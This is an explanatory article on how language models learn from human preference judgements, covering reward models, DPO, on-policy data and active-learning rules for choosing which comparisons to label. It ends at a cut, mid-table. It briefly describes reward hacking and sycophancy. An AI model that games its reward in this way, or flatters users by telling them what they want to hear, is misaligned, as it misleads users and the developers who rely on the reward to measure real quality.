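# Improving language models with active learning, user feedback and expert review

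## How language models learn from human judgements

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, a first stage in which it processes an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model fluent language and wide knowledge, but doesn't teach it to answer a question and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a Senate career and the rights of plant breeders.

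To turn such a model into a useful assistant, developers train it further, a stage known as post-training. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In some, it works on tasks in mathematics or programming, where software can check the result. Neither method covers qualities such as clarity or tone, which have no single correct answer and can't be checked automatically. For these, developers mostly ask people to compare answers. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

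### From choices to rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a person choosing between two answers to the same prompt. PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, includes a simple example. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The two answers, labelled with the person's choice, form a preference pair.

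One such choice settles very little, so developers collect thousands and fit a reward model to them: a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Usually they take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another:

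P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and 1/(1 + e^−2) is about 0.88, so the reward model predicts that A will win about 88 comparisons in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 103 and 101 give the same result as 3 and 1. A high reward therefore does not show that an answer is true, because both answers in a pair may be wrong and the winner may only be less wrong.

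Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A label has a larger effect when the model gave that choice a lower probability. In the example, the model gave A a probability of 0.88, so a choice of A pushes the two rewards further apart with a strength of 0.12, while a choice of B pulls them together with a strength of 0.88.

The formula is an assumption about people, and developers can test it. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), comparing the gap between two answers' rewards with how often people had chosen the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model fitted only to judgements of helpfulness, the results lay very close to the Bradley–Terry curve. When the data also included judgements of harmfulness, the model was slightly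 under-confident.

The last step trains the language model itself, here called the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person takes part in this step, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on any number of answers.

The method is weakest in its reliance on the reward model, which is only an estimate, so training can push the policy towards outputs it overrates. Scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Developers guard against it by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to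 each half. They trained policies against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training was higher. The check probably understates the problem because it can't detect errors common to both halves of the data.

RLHF for general-purpose assistants took its familiar form in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.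 Models and methods have changed a great deal since, but the basic sequence is still to collect people's choices between answers to prompts, train a reward model on those choices, and use it to train the policy.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it rests on a piece of algebra. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any given reward, mathematicians can write down the best policy exactly: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Turning this equation round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

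reward of an answer = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the language model can compute itself. Training is then an ordinary classification problem of adjusting the policy until its implied rewards predict the labels.

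If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. This corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.53, so training on this pair will keep pushing the two answers' probabilities apart for some time.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, with hardly any tuning. Lambert reviewed several later comparisons and put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning. One suspected cause is that DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Training often lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's faster, and it is unclear which other outputs become more likely. Many developers use DPO anyway, because it is simple and quick to rerun, and because the choice of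 data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Old answers and fresh ones

Another suspected cause of the gap is the age of the answers. Plain DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models or by an earlier version of the same model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes three forms of RLHF. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the answers, people label them, and training follows. Periodic RLHF repeats this cycle, each time with answers from the latest policy. Online RLHF updates both the reward model and the policy after every small batch of choices. Answers from the current version of the model are called on-policy data, though developers also use the term for answers from a close relative of the model.

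As a policy improves, its old data no longer represents the answers it gives, so the reward model needs fresh ones. A reward model trained only on mediocre answers has had few examples from which to learn the difference between a good answer and a very good one. In 2022, Anthropic therefore retrained its models roughly every week and gave the new versions to its crowdworkers. To check that the benefit did not come simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from the original model. The other used an even mixture of those answers, answers that a reward model had chosen as the best of several, and answers from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is evidence that better and more varied answers help, but the test did not isolate the effect of the weekly retraining.

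Training a model on its own answers does not always work better than training it on a fixed dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO on one or the other, and measured how often the trained models' answers beat a set of reference answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained 9.5 percentage points from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed dataset. Zephyr, which had previously been trained only to imitate example answers, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed dataset. But once Zephyr had trained on the fixed dataset, a further round on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 from a further round on fixed data. Phi-2, a small model, got slightly worse after training on its own answers.

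Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs variety and later needs quality. That fits the numbers, since a weak model's own answers contain few good examples to choose from. Recently, however, the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, took every chosen answer from one large outside model and every rejected answer from a tiny one, reasoning that a clear difference in quality matters more than which model wrote the text.

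### Who does the judging

The mathematics is indifferent to where a label comes from, but paid annotators, users and specialists offer quite different things.

| | Paid annotators | Users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a judgement | Dollars | Close to nothing, once a product exists | Highest, since it takes professional time |
| Volume | Tens of thousands or more, by contract | Potentially vast | Small |
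| Realism | Often someone else's question | Their own question | Varies: real work or a staged test |
| Competence | General | Know their need, often not the answer | Can find errors others miss |

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. A modest contract with a data vendor might cost $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The developer gets trained annotators who work from written instructions, and controls which questions they see. But the annotators usually have to guess what the author of a prompt wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged of their own contractors. They also don't check everything. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

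Users know what they wanted from an answer. Some of their judgements are explicit feedback, which they give on purpose as a rating or choice. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers also infer implicit feedback from what users do next, such as editing the answer or complaining about it. But people tend to ask about things they do not know, so they may struggle to notice a mistake. They may also reward sycophancy, in which a model tells them what they want to hear.

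Specialists such as mathematicians and physicians can notice mistakes in their fields, but they are few and in demand. Lambert reports that developers have to book labellers for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Some projects get more from each expert by having them write a rubric, a list of criteria that others can apply.

All three now compete with the LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in a person's place for less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not a bias they all share, so the policy learns that bias.

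### Choosing what to ask

When human judgements are expensive, it makes sense to collect the ones that teach the most. Active learning lets the learner choose which examples people label. Similarly, a beginner who can ask a mushroom expert ten questions should ask about two mushrooms that look alike rather than pick ten at random, because most of the random ones would be kinds the beginner already knows.

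In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks a language model whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. A person's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing, since the answers mean the same thing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would give the reward model some information about which answers people consider right. A system's selection rule is the formula it uses to pick the next prompt or pair.

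A good rule for choosing which examples to label has to separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. For example, a beginner may not yet be able to tell two mushrooms apart, but an expert can teach them the difference. Label noise is disagreement or chance in the labels themselves. If the beginner asks which mushroom tastes best, experts may disagree, and asking more of them will not produce agreement.

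Noise of this kind is common in preference data. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The disagreement need not come from carelessness, because even with a reward difference of 2, two people who choose independently according to the Bradley–Terry formula will agree only about 79% of the time.

The two kinds of doubt can look identical, because in both cases the reward model may give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. One way to tell them apart is to fit several reward models to the same labels. If half of them give answer A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, they have learned different things from too little data, and a new label would help decide between them. If they all predict 50%, people are probably split, and another label would add little.

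### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work on these methods proves how many labels are enough to find a good policy, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar model. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of the labels by training the same model on different sets of them and comparing the results. Most of these experiments simulate the human labellers to save money. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices, and Sun and colleagues also had a model do the labelling. Such results apply to human labellers only to the extent that the simulation resembles them.

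Companies that train on their users' reactions can report what happened with real people at large scale, but they often change several things at once and decide for themselves what to publish. Researchers who study conversation logs can see how users respond to a bad answer, but not whether training on those responses would have produced a better one. Dialogues with mathematicians and panels of physicians provide the most competent judgements of whether an answer is correct, but they involve few people. Most of these studies assess a finished model, so they provide only indirect evidence about how to train the next one.

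## What theory says about which answers to have labelled

A developer can estimate how much the reward model will learn from a label before paying for it. The calculation needs only the two answers and the current reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each possible label and determines how much each would change the model. Statisticians developed most of this theory for other kinds of expensive experiments, and researchers have since adapted it to preference pairs.

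### The information in one comparison

In the earlier example, answer A had an 88% chance of winning, so a choice of A pushed the rewards with a strength of 0.12 and a choice of B with a strength of 0.88. The standard measure of a label's information is the average square of this push, which here is 0.88 × 0.12² + 0.12 × 0.88², or about 0.106. For any probability p, this average simplifies to p(1 − p), which in the example is 0.88 × 0.12.

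This quantity peaks at 0.25, when the rewards are equal and p is 0.5. At a reward difference of 3, p is about 0.95 and the quantity falls to about 0.045, so five or six such comparisons give about as much information as one between answers with equal rewards. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a novice reveals little about how strong either player is.

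The reward model has to learn the weights that produce the rewards. Its final layer receives a list of numbers that summarise the prompt and the answer, called features, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters the list has 4,096 entries, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. If two answers differ by d in some feature, then changing that feature's weight changes the reward difference d times as much, and the label's information about the weight is

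information = p(1 − p) × d²

Statisticians call this Fisher information. It adds up over comparisons, and if the other weights are known, the variance of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the total. With d = 1, a hundred comparisons between equally good answers give a total of 25 and a typical error of 0.2, while a hundred at a reward difference of 3 give a total of 4.5 and a typical error of 0.47.

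Pairs of answers with moderately unequal rewards can be more informative to label than evenly matched ones. Suppose two answers can differ in only one feature, which has a weight of 1. If their rewards are equal, their features are identical and the label provides no information. The information is 0.20 at a reward difference of 1, 0.42 at 2, 0.41 at 3 and 0.17 at 5, so it is highest at a moderate difference. With thousands of features, however, two answers can have equal rewards and still be very different, for example because one is more thorough and the other is easier to follow. A choice between two such answers is especially informative.

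### Choosing a set of comparisons

With several features, the Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. D-optimal design picks the set of comparisons that maximizes this matrix's determinant, a single number that grows as the range of plausible weights shrinks.

Suppose a developer can have two pairs of answers labelled and wants to learn the weights of thoroughness and clarity. The current model predicts 50% for every pair, and the answers in each pair differ by 1 in only one of the two features. Using both labels on thoroughness gives information of 0.5 about thoroughness and 0 about clarity, and the determinant is their product, 0. Using one label on each gives a determinant of 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, so D-optimal design spreads the labels across both features.

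Shen and colleagues apply the method only to the reward model's final layer and use the current model's predictions for p. Checking every possible subset of a large pool would take too long, so they rank the pairs by how strongly the determinant for the whole pool depends on each one. One version of their rule also takes into account the labels already collected, so a pair scores highly if those labels still leave its reward difference uncertain.

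A related criterion, G-optimal design, minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that for linear models the two criteria lead to the same plan. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends their theorem to cases where people rank a list of answers.

### Two meanings of 50%

Comparing several reward models shows whether a prediction of 50% reflects a lack of data or a split among people, and Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned the comparison into a formula:

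expected gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

They measured uncertainty as entropy, given here in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a yes-or-no prediction made with 90% confidence has 0.47, and a certain outcome has 0.

| Predictions of four reward models | Average | Variance | Expected gain from a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
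| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |

Suppose the models predict that a person will choose answer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the person chooses A. The two models that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as the other two, and the credibility-weighted average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If all four models predict 0.5, each gives both answers the same probability, so neither choice makes any model more or less credible.

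Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Entropy sampling, an older rule, picks the predictions closest to 50%. It doesn't subtract the randomness in the answers themselves, so it can keep choosing questions whose answers are mostly chance. D-optimal design avoids this if it takes earlier labels into account. Shen and colleagues point out that it matches BALD when beliefs about the weights follow a bell curve.

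BALD is designed to pick one example, retrain the model and then pick the next, which is slow for large networks. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual workaround of scoring all the examples once and taking the top few, but this ignores overlap between them. If the pool contains two copies of the pair on which the four models disagree, their scores add up to 1.06 bits. But once the first copy has a label, labelling the second adds only about 0.21 bits, so the correct total is 0.74.

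Reducing uncertainty about the weights may also do little to improve the predictions a developer cares about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes this criticism and argues that a selection rule needs to account for the inputs the model will face. A reward model might be very uncertain about limericks in Latin, for example, and BALD would select them for labelling even if no user ever asks for one.

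### Measuring disagreement without many models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Training and running many large models takes so much computation that ensembles often have ten members or fewer, according to *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021). An epistemic neural network produces a similar range of predictions from one model. It takes an extra input, a list of random numbers called the index, and gives a different prediction for each index. The spread of these predictions is the measure of disagreement.

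Osband and colleagues built one by attaching a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary large one. The epinet receives the large network's features along with the index, and its output is added to the large network's prediction. Part of the epinet has fixed random weights, which make the predictions vary with the index before training. Training adjusts the rest until the combined predictions fit the data for every likely index. After training, the predictions therefore vary mainly where the data do not determine the answer. This method saves compute because the large network runs only once per input, and the epinet can then process many indices with little compute. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), the epinets were several orders of magnitude smaller than the networks they were attached to, and each prediction averaged over 1,000 indices.

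Osband and colleagues tested such a system by measuring how well it predicts several labels together. In the example with four models, two people asked independently about the disputed pair should agree 82% of the time, because the preference is strong whichever models are right. If all four models correctly predict 0.5, two people should agree only half the time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet predicted several labels together better than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's predictions of single labels. The result shows that the method works for image classifiers, but not how well it measures doubt about human preferences.

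*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes another method, which trains a reward model on an initial set of labels and finds the few directions in which the weights moved most. It then tracks uncertainty only along those directions. A Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, updates the estimate with each new label, so the whole network doesn't need to be retrained.

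### Three goals that compete

Mathematicians study repeated choices under uncertainty as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new ones against playing the best one so far. In a dueling bandit, the gambler picks two machines at a time and learns only which one did better. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory of RLHF back to this problem, with possible answers in place of machines. Theorists usually judge a strategy by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with using the best policy from the start.

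Which comparisons to have labelled depends on what the developer wants to learn. The easiest goal is to find the best answer to each prompt. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the expected loss from picking the wrong top answer shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Earlier guarantees were for recovering the whole policy, with the right probability for every answer, and their error shrank only in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, cutting an error from 1% to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many comparisons under the earlier guarantees and twice as many under Kang's. But Kang assumes that the best answer beats every alternative by some minimum margin, under every reward function the learner considers possible. This is plausible when the prompt is an arithmetic problem, but much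 less so when it asks for a poem.

A developer may instead want a reward model that is accurate about all answers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a reward model can identify the best of three answers while ranking the other two wrongly. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy in training produces many mediocre answers, and the reward model must score the better ones higher.

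The last goal is to produce pairs that train the policy well, and it can conflict with the other two. One rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Their labels carry almost no Fisher information, but the pairs may still give DPO clear examples of what to do and what to avoid. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 relied on such gaps and used no labels. A rule that works well for fitting a reward model may therefore work poorly for building a DPO dataset.

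### Answers that nobody has seen

Selection rules can only choose among answers that have been generated. In online RLHF, the current policy usually generates them, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) argues that this passive exploration rarely produces anything new. If a policy finds an elegant proof once in a million attempts and writes two answers per prompt, the proof will appear about once in 500,000 prompts, and labellers can't express a preference for it until it does.

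Xie and colleagues make the argument precise with a problem that has two possible answers. They consider online DPO, which repeatedly collects labels on the current policy's answers and retrains. They prove that, for any small penalty strength β, some starting model gives the good answer so little probability that online DPO may fail to find it. With a fixed probability, every policy it produces in the first ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls well short of the best one. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, and β values in this range worked best for InstructGPT. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real models resemble it.

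Xie and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of answers the starting model has already given, leaving more probability for unfamiliar ones. This follows a principle called optimism, which is to treat an uncertain option as good, because feedback will correct the mistake if it isn't. They prove that the number of comparisons their method needs does not grow exponentially as β shrinks. They assume that the best policy is among those the model can represent, that no policy's probabilities stray too far from the starting model's, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

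Even so, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lopsided comparisons. The method of Xie and colleagues compares an answer from the current policy with one from the starting model. If the starting model's answer has a reward of 0, a new answer with a reward of 6 wins 99.75% of the time and one with a reward of 8 wins 99.97%, so telling the two new answers apart takes many labels. Compared with an answer that has a reward of 6, they would win 50% and 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore periodically replace the starting model in these comparisons with a recently trained policy, and they prove that this removes the exponential growth.

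In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) show that optimism can also lead to the wrong comparisons. In one of their examples, a good answer has a reward of 1 and two poor answers each have a reward of 0. An earlier optimistic algorithm keeps trying the poor answers because there is still uncertainty about how they compare with the good one. But it takes both answers in each comparison from the same policy, so it mostly compares the poor answers with each other. Li and Yan instead compare answers from the latest policy with answers from the one before. Their guarantee covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and the bound on regret grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. For language, the list would contain every possible text, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

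*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can act on its current best estimate, with no bonus for novelty, and its regret will grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is possible because a penalty, weighted by β, keeps the policy close to the starting model. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best policy can make an answer at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the starting model does, so any answer worth using often must already turn up occasionally. But the bound on regret is multiplied by the same factor, which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and more than 10^43 at β = 0.01. The result is therefore compatible with the case for deliberate exploration. Passive exploration is enough when the policy has to stay close to the starting model, and the case for deliberate exploration is strongest when developers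 want answers the starting model would almost never give.

### A guarantee that depends on the problem

Most guarantees in this field describe the worst case, so they don't show that easy problems need fewer labels. Zhao and Jun provide a guarantee that adapts to the problem's difficulty. In their setting, a developer has a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers, and wants to know which answer people prefer for every prompt. The labels collected so far give an estimate of the reward difference between each pair of answers, with a margin of error.

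Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3 ± 2 and for another 0.2 ± 0.5. The first range, from 1 to 5, lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second, from −0.3 to 0.7, includes zero, so the winner is still in doubt. G-optimal design would try to narrow the first estimate because its margin of error is wider. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin of error and labels the pair with the highest result. The results here are −1 and 0.3, so it labels the second pair.

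Zhao and Jun show how much this can save with an example in which the pairs have nothing in common. One pair has a small reward difference, ε, and all the others have a difference of 1. With d pairs, reducing the widest margin each time takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

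Their general guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm, which identifies the winner of every pair with a probability the developer chooses in advance. The number of labels it needs depends on how closely matched the pairs in the pool really are. The main term in that number is sure to be near the theoretical minimum only if the largest reward difference in the pool is small. It can be about 3 times the minimum if that difference is 3, and about 2,750 times if it is 10.

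The algorithm also has to collect a second set of labels for the pairs it has chosen, because its final margins of error are valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used to calculate them.

The guarantee assumes that there are no exact ties and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. It covers only the sign of each reward difference, while reinforcement learning also uses the size. Meeting it also concentrates labels on near-ties, where a mistake does the least harm. Halving the gap between two answers roughly quadruples the labels needed to find the better one, but halves the harm of choosing the wrong one. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the policy trained on it.

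### Assumptions that fail in practice

The formulas for Fisher information treat features as fixed, but training a reward model usually changes the whole network, including the features. A pair that looked informative under the old features may not be informative under the new ones. Liu, Shi and Sun note that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

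Most of the theory also assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences. Suppose half of a product's users prefer the detailed answer in a pair 90% of the time, and the other half prefer the short one 90% of the time. The pooled labels split evenly. With enough labels, every reward model in an ensemble will predict a 0.5 probability that the detailed answer is preferred, and BALD will stop selecting the pair, although each user has a clear preference. Finding out which group a user belongs to would help far more than another label. Some newer methods estimate each annotator's reliability separately, or choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. But as Liu, Shi and Sun point out, a developer must first decide whether the aim is an average preference, the preference of a particular group or a separate one for each person.

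Finally, active learning needs accurate estimates of uncertainty. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels can share a mistake, and a rule that selects cases where the models disagree will then miss the cases that would reveal it. Choosing pairs based on earlier labels also invalidates many standard margins of error, and Liu, Shi and Sun describe finding reliable replacements as a largely open problem.

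## Experiments comparing chosen labels with random ones

To test a selection rule, researchers train one copy of a model on pairs selected by the rule and another on the same number of pairs chosen at random. Results so far range from a large saving in labels to none at all, and in some tests the selected labels give worse results than random ones. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies differ in whether the labels train a reward model or a policy, and in which answers are available for selection.

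### Early tests

Asking people about the cases on which models disagree dates back to the start of modern RLHF. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between short video clips of the systems' behaviour. They fitted several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

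*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models, using an epistemic neural network to measure uncertainty. The best rule tested was double Thompson sampling, which picks each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. It reached high performance with far fewer labels than the usual practice of comparing whatever answers the language model produces. The labels updated only the reward model, so the experiment did not test whether they would train a better policy.

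In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained the policy with DPO. To choose which pairs of answers to label, they first kept the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable. The policy then wrote two answers to each of these prompts, and they kept the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is the reward DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. GPT-4 supplied the labels. When it labeled a sample of 50 pairs twice, its labels matched more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. With models of about a billion parameters, the method improved win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

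Although the theory favours uncertain comparisons, Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with a large predicted difference. They were looking for confident mistakes, because surprising labels push the rewards hardest. Suppose the model gives one answer in each pair an 88% chance of winning. If it is right about only half of these pairs, the average squared push is 0.5 × 0.12² + 0.5 × 0.88², or 0.39, compared with 0.25 for a pair at 50%. If it is right about 88% of them, the average is only 0.11. The rule should therefore work best early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong.

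### A tenfold saving

The largest saving in labels so far comes from Asghari and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one simulated choice per prompt. Their full method processes prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the winner of each pair, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary most. After every batch, it updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy beat the starting model as often as one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000 labels.

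Active selection produces only part of this saving, because the full method also learns from fresh answers. To separate the two effects, Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updates after every batch but picks two of the 16 answers at random for labeling. This version did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the pair with the greatest variance did better still. They show the comparison as learning curves and give a number only for the combined gain, so the tenfold figure does not measure the value of selection alone.

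Other changes also contributed. Online training tended to improve a policy for a while and then ruin it. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal. The offline version had no nudge and trained its policy on random pairs of answers, while the online versions also used the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. The fairest test of selection is therefore the comparison between the two online versions, which differ mainly in how they choose pairs.

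The study also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million chosen labels matching a billion offline ones. This figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted both learning curves with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants estimated for each method. The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends one curve fivefold and the other five-thousandfold. It assumes that both win rates keep climbing towards 100% along the same curves.

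### Pairs with a wide gap in quality

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so the better one doesn't have to be very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither answer is better than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

In their simplest test, they tried to make a small Llama model write more bold section headings. It initially wrote 5.9 per answer, and training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. The pairs taught it to write more headings but didn't teach it a limit. Reversing the labels on these pairs reduced the number to 1.1, while using pairs in which both answers had three headings changed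 almost nothing.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of seven sizes, always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired answers' scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tülu 3 dataset, which is normally used for this model, gave 63.0, although its answers came from much stronger models and its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000.

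A gap in quality between the paired answers did not always help. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters, with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the model trained on them got worse. Both answers were much better than its own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, so the model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

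The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took this approach. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined it with active learning. The researchers had 30 open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated every answer's reward with a margin of error. Each selection rule then picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt, and a large Qwen model scored both to decide which was better. They used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

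Three of the rules came from research on dueling bandits. InfoMax picks the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws a random value from each answer's range of plausible rewards, picks the answer with the highest value, and repeats the draw to find a second answer. MaxMinLCB picks the answer whose worst-case chance of beating any rival is highest, then pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it.

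Melikidze and colleagues added two rules of their own for choosing pairs with wide gaps. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest value from one random draw with the lowest from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the margins of error allow.

Suppose the plausible rewards range from 2 to 4 for answer A, 1 to 5 for B and −1 to 0 for C. All three bandit rules compare A with B, because either could be the best and the outcome is uncertain. DRTS always compares C with one of the other two. DeltaUCB compares B with C, whose rewards could differ by up to 6.

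The table gives the judge's average scores for the answers each rule selected, and the improvement over the untrained model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The last column gives results on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Score of preferred / rejected answer | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
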